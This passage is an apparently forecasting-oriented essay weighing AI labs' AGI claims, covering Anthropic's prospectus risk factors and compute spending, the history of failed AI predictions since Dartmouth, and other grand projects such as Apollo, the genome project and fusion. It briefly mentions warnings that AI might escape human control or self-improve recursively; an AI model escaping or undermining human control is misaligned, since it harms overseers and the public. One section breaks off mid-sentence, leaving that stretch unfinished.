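Anthropic also told investors how it could fall short. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes its warning that without enough computing power it might be "unable to train models that remain competitive with those of our competitors". Parekh notes that the company expects revenue growth to slow, possibly by a lot. These warnings concern Anthropic's own business, so an investor worried that AI progress might stall for everyone would learn little from them.

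On November 2 Anthropic amended the filing to be more specific. According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), it wrote that it might soon reach the level of AI-driven acceleration at which its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, calls for extra precautions. It based this on internal measurements and its expectations for its next models, and judged that no existing model had crossed the threshold. It also admitted that it had once noticed a large speed-up in its research only after the fact.

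This is far more useful than a mission statement, because Anthropic refers to a threshold it had already written down and to measurements that could have come out differently. But it said only that it might reach the threshold soon, and it said so in the risk factors, where a prospectus lists what could go wrong. Companies get into legal trouble for leaving out a risk they knew about, but hardly ever for including one that never materialises, so their lawyers include nearly everything. Ortutay counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's. If a risk is listed, you can infer that somebody at the company thought it was possible, but not that they thought it was likely.

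Optimistic statements carry the opposite legal danger. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 generally protects American companies that are already public from liability in private lawsuits over forecasts, if they identified them as forecasts and attached meaningful warnings. But Congress excluded statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so a prospectus like Anthropic's isn't covered. And under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue a company over a materially false statement in its registration documents without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

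This is less strict than it sounds. In *Omnicare* (2015) the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong, although a company can be liable if it never held the opinion or left out facts that undercut its basis. An older SEC rule, Rule 175, protects forecasts in filings if the company made them in good faith and with a reasonable basis. Many courts also accept that specific warnings can offset an optimistic prediction in the same document, so one purpose of those 93 pages is to protect the document's optimistic statements.

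Building the prospectus around closing the loop would have been a serious legal risk if Anthropic's leaders privately thought it was impossible, so the prospectus is fairly good evidence that they mean what they say. But the law mostly leaves investors to judge whether they are right.

### The computing bill

Anthropic has also promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power, but estimates of the total differ, presumably because the writers counted different contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, found that the first version of the prospectus left the total blank. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) puts it at more than $530 billion over eight to ten years, and Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*, at up to $567 billion. Parekh and Mowshowitz both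 put it at roughly $800 billion. Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes an article in The Register that puts it at nearly $1 trillion.

Even the lowest of these figures, $530 billion, is nearly eight years of Anthropic's revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when it took in about $17 billion. A company is unlikely to sign contracts this large just to look ambitious.

But the contracts are better evidence that Anthropic expects AI to sell well than that it expects AGI. Parekh calculates that the company spent about $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in early 2025, and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. Customers are now paying for a lot of compute because they want to use existing models. A company that expected AI to improve only moderately but sell very well might have signed many of the same contracts.

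Research spending is stronger evidence. Garfinkle reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion, around 60% of its revenue, on compute for model research and development in the first half of 2026. That money went towards models it couldn't yet sell. But the spending has another possible explanation, since a lab that stops improving its models will lose its customers to one that keeps improving its own, whether or not anybody ever reaches AGI.

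The spending is also a weaker signal because others bear much of the cost. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic and also sell it compute, so some of the money they invest comes back to them as revenue. Some of the commitments are also maximums. Garfinkle describes a deal with SpaceX worth "up to" $120.5 billion through 2029, which may leave room to spend less.

Suppose a leading lab would make commitments on this scale in 80% of the cases where AGI is coming by 2035, and in 50% of the cases where AI only becomes a very good business. Learning of the commitments would then raise a 20% probability of AGI by 2035 to about 29%. These percentages are invented, but I think a gap much bigger than the one between 80% and 50% would be hard to defend. A company can also spend heavily on a sincere belief that turns out to be mistaken, as Meta did on the metaverse.

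### Are the warnings advertising too?

So far the labs' incentives all seem to favour sounding optimistic. Yet Anthropic's leaders often warn that their technology could be catastrophic, and these warnings, at least, might seem more credible because they go against the company's interests.

Many people think the labs' warnings about the dangers of their products are a subtler kind of promotion. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and presents them as bad news. He was complaining about outside critics, such as writers who believed everything social media companies told advertisers about their power over people's minds. Others have since made the same complaint about the labs, arguing that a company that warns its product might escape human control is also claiming that the product is remarkably powerful.

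Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* asked whether the June report was more "marketing hype and bluster" and suggested that its real message was a need for more compute. A Miami Herald columnist noted that Anthropic had expanded its most powerful model a day after filing to go public, and wrote that the safety message and the growth machine "run on the same calendar". Ortutay writes that the combination of enormous risk and potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, since the company courts business customers by emphasising how careful it is.

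There is some truth to this, but it doesn't fit the prospectus well. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger there, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating the problem of controlling its models as fairly ordinary. If talk of catastrophe helped sell shares, you would expect Anthropic to emphasize it in the document written to sell them.

Anthropic has also been penalized for restricting how its models are used. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, recounts that the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with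 Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic told investors that the fight could make customers delay or abandon purchases. The dispute suggests that Anthropic cared about more than looking principled, since it could have done that with less harm to its business.

Then, at the end of November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. The delay passes Spence's test for a good signal, because the net loss is greater for a lab that is bluffing. A lab that thought its next model was harmless would lose the same six weeks and gain only a better reputation, whereas a lab that was truly worried would also avoid a danger.

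It is still a fairly small cost for a company that, according to Garfinkle, spent over $3 billion on marketing in half a year. The Pentagon dispute, though expensive, concerned what the military may do with existing models, so it offers almost no evidence about AGI. The warnings have not won Anthropic universal goodwill. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) publicly rebukes the company for pursuing what it warns about.

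My overall impression of this evidence would be — 

### Promises that change the odds

Sociologists of technology have long studied announcements as causes. Harro van Lente's *Promising Technology* (1993) describes how a promise can turn into an obligation.

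## What became of earlier promises to build thinking machines?

Researchers have promised a machine as intelligent as a person since the 1950s, often with a date, and governments and companies paid for several attempts. The dates passed and no such machine appeared. Sceptics often cite this history as a reason to ignore what today's labs say. It is a fairly good reason to distrust the labs' dates, but a much weaker reason to think nobody can build the machine, because a lot of what the early researchers promised did eventually arrive.

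### One summer at Dartmouth

Artificial intelligence got its name in a funding application. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) proposed that ten people spend two months of the following summer working on the subject at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, and asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500. According to an encyclopedia article, *Dartmouth workshop*, the foundation's Robert Morison was unsure it would pay for such a visionary project. The foundation eventually gave $7,500.

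The 1955 "Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. That conjecture came with no deadline, and nobody has refuted it. For the summer itself, the proposal promised only a "significant advance" on at least one of several problems, which included using language, forming abstractions and getting machines to improve themselves.

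The summer workshop launched the field of AI but produced no such advance. The best program anyone brought, a theorem prover by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, had largely been written before the workshop began. Fifty years later, McCarthy said the workshop had disappointed him mainly because "AI is harder than we thought". Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the remark in a study he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on early AI forecasts.

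Early AI researchers underestimated how much computing power they would need, and many later forecasts repeated the mistake. McCarthy and colleagues conceded that the computers of 1955 might be too small and slow, but they thought the major obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of them. In 1961 Minsky still thought it possible, though doubtful, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. Muehlhauser points out that a Samsung phone from 2015 is about 2.9 million times faster than an IBM 704.

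### Four predictions for 1967

On November 14, 1957, Simon gave an after-dinner talk in Pittsburgh that he had written with Newell. They published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They claimed that "there are now in the world machines that think" and made four forecasts for the next ten years, which Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints.

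| Forecast | By late 1967 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | No | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | No | A program settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996; AI systems proved far more famous conjectures in 2026 |
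| A computer will write music that critics find aesthetically valuable | No clear case | In the 1990s David Cope's program wrote imitations of Bach that fooled some audiences; critics still disagree about their worth |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about them | No | Never most, though psychologists borrowed many ideas from computing |

None of Simon and Newell's four predictions came true by their own deadline. The predictions had some basis, though. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in the style of Palestrina, and others played decent checkers and rudimentary chess. Simon and Newell assumed the rest would follow as quickly as these programs had appeared.

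The chess forecast came true after forty years instead of ten, and in a way that would have disappointed Simon and Newell, who made it. They wanted programs to use heuristics, the rules of thumb people rely on when they can't work through every possibility. Deep Blue used some chess knowledge, but it owed most of its strength to special chips that examined around 200 million positions a second.

More importantly, beating Kasparov didn't lead to general intelligence. Simon's student Edward Feigenbaum and the historian Pamela McCorduck recalled in a 1983 book that early researchers thought whatever explained great chess would also explain human intellect in general. Someone can correctly predict that a machine will reach a milestone and still be badly wrong about what it will be able to do next.

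### "Any work that a man can do"

In 1960 Simon went further and wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date the sentence to 1965, when he reprinted it in the collection *The Shape of Automation*.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as face-to-face service and work in rough surroundings. But people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them. If a machine is ten times as good as you at accounting and twice as good at gardening, you still have a comparative advantage in gardening. So Simon's expectation about jobs is weak evidence that he meant something less than human-level AI.

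Simon made other claims that year that were just as strong. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, quotes several of them in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. Simon expected that in "much less than 25 years" it would be technically possible to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations". By 1980 companies had robots that could weld and computers that could do payroll, but nothing close to machines that could do every job.

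Minsky was only slightly more careful. In 1961, aged 33, he said machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016 without seeing this happen. In 1967 he wrote that he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, the forecast period ended in the 1990s.

The most famous forecast attributed to Minsky is probably not genuine. In November 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky had told him there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. According to histories by McCorduck and Daniel Crevier that Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky denied saying this as soon as he saw the article. He later called the quotation "made up".

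There are good reasons to believe Minsky. Darrach misspelled the robot's name in his headline and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He described the robot hurrying from office to office, but one of its developers said the team had never demonstrated anything for him. Minsky's written rebuttal has not been found, and he was an optimist, so he could have said something vaguely similar. Still, the quotation is not reliable evidence of what AI researchers believed in 1970.

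The mathematician I. J. Good is a better-documented example. He expected that a sufficiently intelligent machine would design an even better one and set off an "explosion", an early version of the idea of recursive self-improvement. In 1962 he guessed that this would happen in 1978, 16 years later. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years, which was then 24 years away.

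Stanford's AI project may be the closest early parallel to a modern lab's mission. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy started it in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine within ten years, and that this seemed plausible at the time. Moravec was looking back after 25 years, and McCarthy's own later estimates were very wide. In 1977 he said it would take "five to 500 years".

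### Not everyone believed it

Some of the field's founders thought human-level AI might need only a couple of decades, but Muehlhauser read the original sources and found that the vast majority of early AI papers don't mention how soon it might come. He concluded that the impression that the whole field expected thinking machines by 1980 is exaggerated. He suspects that doubters had less reason to write about timing.

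Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines getting smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever came up. In 1972 Donald Michie, who ran the leading British AI lab, surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. About 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50 years. The roughly three-quarters who thought it would take more than 20 years were right.

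The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had also published a detailed attack on the AI methods of the time in 1965. Muehlhauser expected to find it unconvincing but came to think it was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He guesses that he might have been swept up in the excitement if he had studied the field for fewer than 15 hours and talked mostly to people like Simon and Minsky. If he had studied it for more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon's view.

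Muehlhauser admits that this is hard to judge in hindsight. But his account suggests that outsiders in the 1960s went wrong partly by listening to the most quotable experts. People today who get their forecasts from the heads of AI companies could be making the same mistake.

### Two official reviews

At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said he would bet that an IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Three years later Pierce became chairman of a committee that asked much the same question about machine translation.

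Translation was the first part of AI to get serious government money. In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated selected Russian sentences into English. The project's leader, Léon Dostert, predicted that machines might be translating in important fields within three to five years. The American military and the CIA wanted to read Soviet science, so they paid for a decade of research.

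Pierce's Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC, 1966) concluded that there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text" and that none was in immediate prospect. It estimated that about $20 million had been spent so far. In *ALPAC*, a history of the report, Hutchins (1996) thinks the true figure for American translation research was nearer $12 million or $13 million, because the committee's figure included grants for computer equipment and other things.

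The quality was poor, but cost mattered at least as much to the committee. One government agency had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 a month. At the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, documents took 109 days to go through the machine system, largely because people had to correct and produce the output afterwards. Outside contractors could take as little as 65 days, so even a moderately better program would have been hard to justify.

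Hutchins thinks the committee was right to be sceptical but unfair in places. It printed samples from systems of the time next to sentences from the 1954 demonstration and observed that the older ones read better. They did because the demonstration program only had to handle a small set of sentences prepared for it. But the comparison also showed that demonstrations had made translation look much closer than it was.

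Substantial American funding stopped for about twenty years. Nelson (1967), reporting for *Science*, found few institutions still working on machine translation. Some projects had ended before the report came out, and a few continued into the 1970s.

Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for most of the country's AI research, then asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an independent opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he wrote that people had entered the field around 1950 and 1960 with high hopes, and that "in no part of the field" had discoveries produced the major impact that had been promised.

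Lighthill put much of the blame on what he called the combinatorial explosion. A chess player usually has about 35 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead, counting both sides, means considering 35¹⁰ sequences, or nearly 3 quadrillion. Programs that did well on a tabletop of toy blocks ran into the same difficulty when researchers gave them larger problems. The only solution anyone had found was to give a program human knowledge of one particular subject, which meant the program was no longer general.

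He was kinder about psychology, where he thought computer models had helped researchers rule out theories of the mind that couldn't be made to work. That is about as close as Simon and Newell's fourth forecast came to success.

In 1972, respected scientists were still writing to Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He responded by comparing earlier predictions with what had happened since. This approach, known as the outside view, worked well for those dates but less well for particular technologies. He thought recognising handwritten characters appeared "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s American banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques.

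Lighthill's independence is also open to question. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) cites the historian Jon Agar's work on the episode, *What is science for?* (2020), as showing that the Council steered Lighthill quite strongly towards the findings it expected. Haigh goes further, saying that the Council wanted a justification for withdrawing money from Michie's lab in Edinburgh. That makes the funding cuts poor evidence about AI's prospects, though Lighthill's list of disappointments is no less accurate for it.

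Britain then lost confidence in the field for most of a decade, and the US Congress restricted the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, to work with a direct military purpose. Many accounts call this period the first "AI winter", a collapse in money and interest, but Haigh found that membership of the main American association for AI researchers grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. He thinks a few elite labs suffered while the field as a whole grew steadily. By then most researchers had stopped promising human-level machines.

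### Three big projects of the 1980s

The next boom was in expert systems, programs that reason with rules drawn from interviews with specialists, such as "if the patient has these symptoms, suspect this infection". Digital Equipment Corporation said that its system for configuring computer orders and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement was mainly about useful, narrow products, and he knows of only three published individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. This boom is therefore a weaker precedent for today's labs than the 1960s are, although three large projects did have bigger ambitions.

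Japan's trade ministry launched the ten-year Fifth Generation project in 1982. Its planners wanted computers that could reason, converse in ordinary language and translate with a vocabulary of 100,000 words at 90% accuracy. They proposed to do this with parallel machines designed to run logic programs, which draw conclusions from stored facts and rules.

Japan's Fifth Generation computer project cost roughly $400 million. Its engineers built fast parallel machines, but the machines didn't understand language, and Japanese computer companies had little use for them. Ordinary chips had improved so quickly that specialised hardware was no longer worth building. In 1992 Japan's trade ministry offered the project's software free to anyone.

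Foreign governments had meanwhile treated Japan's plan almost as a forecast. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how Feigenbaum warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles, and called for "a kind of space shuttle program" for knowledge systems. Britain started its Alvey programme, Europe started ESPRIT, and American companies formed the research consortium MCC. Japan's announcement attracted funding on three continents, but the intelligent computers still didn't appear, which shows that a performative expectation can fund an attempt without making the chosen method work.

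The US military responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA, as ARPA was now called, spent about $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993, according to the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman. DARPA promised Congress military applications, including a vehicle that could drive itself. Its planners assumed that existing methods for vision, language and expert reasoning were basically good enough and needed only better hardware.

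Computer vision turned out not to be ready. DARPA gave up on its flagship vehicle at the end of 1987 and later redirected its computing research towards large numerical calculations. Still, speech recognition progressed well, and driving research that DARPA had supported at Carnegie Mellon became an important foundation for later self-driving cars.

The computer scientist Doug Lenat conceived Cyc, the most ambitious of the three. He thought AI systems failed because they lacked common sense, the millions of things people know but rarely write down, such as that a person can't be in two places at once. He proposed to enter this knowledge by hand, which he estimated would take about 2,000 person-years. He expected Cyc would then know enough to learn the rest by reading. Lenat planned on about a decade and called a 1990 paper on the project a "midterm report".

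Haigh writes that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC. These figures look more like totals for the whole consortium, since 400 people would have finished 2,000 person-years of work in five years. Cyc never became able to take over its own education, which Haigh says is partly because a single consistent knowledge base is impossible to build. A private company took over Cyc in the mid-1990s, and the system has since grown to about 30 million rules.

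Expert systems did badly too. They were supposed to save companies from hiring scarce experts, but their rules had to be kept up to date, and by 1989 Digital Equipment Corporation had 59 technical staff doing that. Most companies couldn't afford so many, and the market collapsed.

Some insiders had anticipated this. At a conference in 1984, when AI firms were multiplying, the Yale professor Drew McDermott asked his colleagues to imagine a worst case in which, five years later, Strategic Computing had collapsed, the Fifth Generation had made no progress, every startup had failed and researchers were renaming their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". The next decade was closer to this scenario than to any of the official plans.

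### Ninety-five predictions

Famous failures are a poor measure of how well people forecast, because they are famous for being wrong. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to be more systematic in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They used a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) had assembled from the literature. Ninety-five of these gave a date for human-level AI.

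Armstrong turned each of the 95 predictions into a single year. If someone gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if someone named the year by which the chance reached 50%, he used that year. This took some judgement, especially for phrases like "during this century".

The predictions varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. Even so, of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. If the predictions had been spread evenly over the next 75 years, about 13% would have fallen in that ten-year window. The popular joke that AI is always twenty years away therefore has some truth to it. Twenty years is convenient because it is close enough to make the work seem important and far enough off that nobody will hold the forecaster to it.

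They also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The theory did poorly, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted result, that experts and non-experts made practically the same predictions, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their database had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. Several people, including Good and Moravec, were in both groups, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

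Armstrong then redid part of the analysis with better categories, and AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* gives the results. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions put human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. The samples are small, but the results fit the idea that people who are optimistic about AGI are more likely to choose to work on it.

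Even with the correction, the predictions contradict one another far too much for most of them to be accurate. But the database is limited evidence. Muehlhauser looked at a trimmed version with 65 forecasts and found that about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Only five were by the earliest scientists. Armstrong and Sotala had only 15 failed predictions to examine, since most of the dates in their database were still in the future.

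### Decades late, by other methods

The strongest reason not to treat this history as proof that AI forecasts are worthless is that many of the promised abilities now exist.

| What they promised | When they expected it | When it came | Method they were counting on | Method that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chess champion | 1967 | 1997 | Human-like rules of thumb | Enormous searches on special chips |
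| Useful machine translation | Late 1950s | 2000s and 2010s | Dictionaries and grammar rules | Statistics, then neural networks, learned from translated text |
| Vehicles that drive themselves | Early 1990s | Around 2020, as driverless taxis in a few cities | Early computer vision and hand-written rules | Neural networks, better sensors and detailed maps |
| A machine that learns by reading | 1990s | Around 2020 | Millions of hand-entered facts | Neural networks trained on huge amounts of text |

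Anyone who said in 1975 that machines would never translate well or learn from books was also wrong, and by a wider margin than Simon. The failures are strong evidence against the predicted dates and the methods, but only weak evidence against the possibility of building thinking machines.

The change of method is probably the more important problem for forecasters. Neural networks were on the Dartmouth agenda in 1955, but most of the field later abandoned them. In 1983 Elaine Rich's popular AI textbook dismissed learning programs that start from a random network in two sentences, because none had had any success. Large language models start from random networks. Researchers in 1983 couldn't have sensibly predicted when a machine would learn by reading, because they were working on the wrong kind of machine.

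Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between grind, which is progress that comes from more work and money, and insight, which requires an idea nobody has had yet. People forecast grind fairly well. They note that mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will solve a major problem, which takes insight. McCarthy made the same point in 1977, when he said that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that the Einsteins should come first.

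The labs are confident largely because they believe the fundamental discoveries have been made and most of what remains is large-scale engineering. They have a better case than their predecessors, since they can buy millions of times more computing power than Minsky had and their systems already do a wide range of things instead of working only on toy problems. If the labs are right, the long delays of the past are a poor guide to the next decade. But if AGI needs another change of method as large as the one from hand-written rules to neural networks, a lab's predicted date is not much more reliable than Simon's was, since he also had working programs and thought he had found the right method.

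## How did other grand technical ambitions turn out?

People in other fields have announced goals as ambitious as AGI, and some of them succeeded on schedule. NASA landed astronauts on the Moon by the end of the 1960s, the deadline President Kennedy had set, but physicists have been promising fusion power since the 1950s and have not yet delivered it. The early history of AI, taken alone, might make big technical promises seem less reliable than they are.

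Of the eight ambitions discussed here, people achieved three, achieved one late, and have so far missed or backed away from four. Eight cases are too few to show how often such projects succeed, but they do suggest what to look for in a plan to build AGI.

### Kennedy's two promises

On May 25, 1961, Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home safely "before this decade is out". By then the United States had put one man in space, for fifteen minutes. NASA met the goal in July 1969, five months before the deadline. The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion, or well over $250 billion in today's money.

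Kennedy had asked for technical advice before he made the promise. Wernher von Braun, NASA's leading rocket engineer, told the White House in April 1961 that the country had "an excellent chance" of beating the Soviets to a crewed landing, possibly by 1967 or 1968. He reasoned that the trip needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as anything the Soviets had, so they had no real head start. He could make this kind of estimate because the physics of getting to the Moon was centuries old. The remaining work was an enormous amount of engineering, and Congress paid for it, giving NASA more than 4% of federal spending in 1966.

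Two years after the Moon speech, Kennedy promised a supersonic airliner. He wanted it to be "commercially successful" and better than Concorde, which Britain and France were already developing, and officials hoped airlines would be flying it by around 1970. Boeing won the contract with a design that would cruise at 2.7 times the speed of sound. Its movable wings were too heavy, so Boeing started again with fixed ones. Congress cut off funding in March 1971, by which time the government had spent roughly $1 billion and Boeing had not finished a prototype.

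Supersonic airliners were physically possible, as a Soviet one showed by flying on the last day of 1968. Concorde followed two months later. But they burned a great deal of fuel per passenger, and public objections to sonic booms ruled out most overland routes. Only 14 Concordes carried paying passengers. Supersonic airliners had to keep attracting customers, unlike NASA's Moon program, which could succeed with one landing at almost any price.

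OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "economically valuable work", which makes it a bit like the airliner. A system that could do an accountant's job but cost a hundred times an accountant's salary would be a major scientific achievement, but few businesses would use it for their accounting.

### The genome and the brain

The Human Genome Project began in October 1990 with a plan to read the roughly 3 billion letters of human DNA in fifteen years for $3 billion. Its leaders declared it complete in April 2003, two years early and slightly under budget.

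Biologists already knew how to read DNA when the Human Genome Project started. Frederick Sanger had published a workable method in 1977, and the project mostly needed to make it faster and cheaper. Progress was easy to measure because laboratories could count the letters they had read and check how many were wrong. From 1998 they also had a private competitor, Celera, which gave them a good reason to work faster.

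The Human Genome Project was declared complete with about 8% of the genome still missing, and researchers didn't fill in the gaps until 2022. The medical benefits have also come more slowly than politicians suggested. When scientists announced a first draft in 2000, President Clinton said it would revolutionize the treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases". So even when a project meets its technical goal, its sponsors may have been far too optimistic about what would follow. The same could be true of the cures and economic growth that lab leaders expect from AGI.

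In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED audience that building a human brain in a computer was possible and that "we can do it in 10 years". In 2013 the European Union chose the Human Brain Project, which he led, for a decade-long research programme worth about €1 billion. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed a letter of protest the following year, partly because they thought the simulation was premature. The project changed its leadership in 2015 and moved towards brain atlases and software for researchers. That same year, Markram's own group published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 after spending about €600 million, roughly €400 million of it from the EU, and nobody had simulated a human brain.

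The main trouble, which a bigger computer wouldn't have fixed, was that nobody knew what a simulation had to include. Geneticists knew what a letter of DNA was, but Markram's team had to guess which details of a neuron mattered, and there was no agreed way to check whether the result worked like a brain. In 1986 biologists mapped the wiring of a worm with only 302 neurons, but they still couldn't fully simulate the worm by 2019, Markram's deadline.

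The genome project and the brain simulation were superficially quite similar. Each had eminent scientists, a budget in or near the billions, and a plan to solve a problem in biology largely by scaling up machines. People who think AGI is close tend to compare the labs' work to the genome project, because they think the method already exists and only needs to be scaled up, while many sceptics think it is more like the brain simulation.

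### Fusion's moving dates

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, opening a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control it "within the next two decades". In 1980 the US Congress passed a law setting a goal of a demonstration power plant by about 2000. Seven partners, including the EU, the United States and China, later agreed to build ITER, a fusion reactor in France that was supposed to start up in 2016. Its managers now plan to begin research operations in 2034, and the cost has passed €20 billion.

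Some of fusion's famous failed forecasts depended on funding that never came, which gives its supporters a decent excuse. A US government plan from 1976 gave several possible dates for a working plant, depending on how much the government spent, and at the lowest level of funding there would never be one. Congress then provided much less than the faster schedules required. The AI labs could hardly use the same excuse, given how much money they have.

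Money is only part of the explanation. Hot plasma also turned out to be much harder to confine than physicists had expected, and they could learn what was wrong with one large machine only by building the next, which took years.

In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California finally got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had put into the fuel, about 3.15 megajoules from 2.05. The lasers drew around 300 megajoules from the grid. In *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post on the blog of Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), Shankland (2026) writes that NIF is still the only machine to have achieved net fusion energy, and predicts that SPARC, a reactor CFS is building in Massachusetts, will be next.

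Investors have become much more enthusiastic. The fusion industry has raised $14.2 billion since 2021, according to *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public* (Marshall, 2026), although nobody has proved the technology at commercial scale. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) raised $1.8 billion in 2021, $863 million in 2025 and another $1 billion this summer, according to *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (World Nuclear News, 2026). In 2021 the company expected SPARC, its demonstration reactor, to be running by 2025. In August 2026 its chief executive said the reactor was "about 80% complete", and Trabish (2026), in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*, found experts divided about how soon anyone could sell fusion power.

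Helion Energy is the most interesting of these companies for interpreting OpenAI, because Sam Altman has backed it. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that Helion reached a valuation of $15.5 billion by promising commercial fusion years before its competitors. Helion first said its Polaris prototype would demonstrate "net electricity", meaning more than the machine consumes, as soon as 2024. Its stated goal is now only to demonstrate electricity from fusion, which could be a tiny amount. Helion said the old term had caused confusion, but Neuhauser points out that people in the industry use it all the time.

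Helion has made a similar change to its plans for Orion, its first commercial plant. As recently as last December it said the plant would produce at least 50 megawatts after an initial ramp-up, and it had promised to start supplying Microsoft in 2028. Helion now says on its website that Orion will "begin initial operations in 2028", without defining that phrase. A Helion executive told a conference this summer that "in no universe" would the plant be running at its full 50 megawatts that year. Two plasma physicists have also questioned, in published papers, whether Helion's approach can work. The company replies that its design recovers electricity much more efficiently than they assume.

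Helion kept its target date but changed what was supposed to happen by then. OpenAI did much the same with its 2028 target for an automated researcher. Changes like these are easy to miss if you remember only the year, so it helps to record a company's exact words when it announces a target.

### Rockets that land and cars that drive

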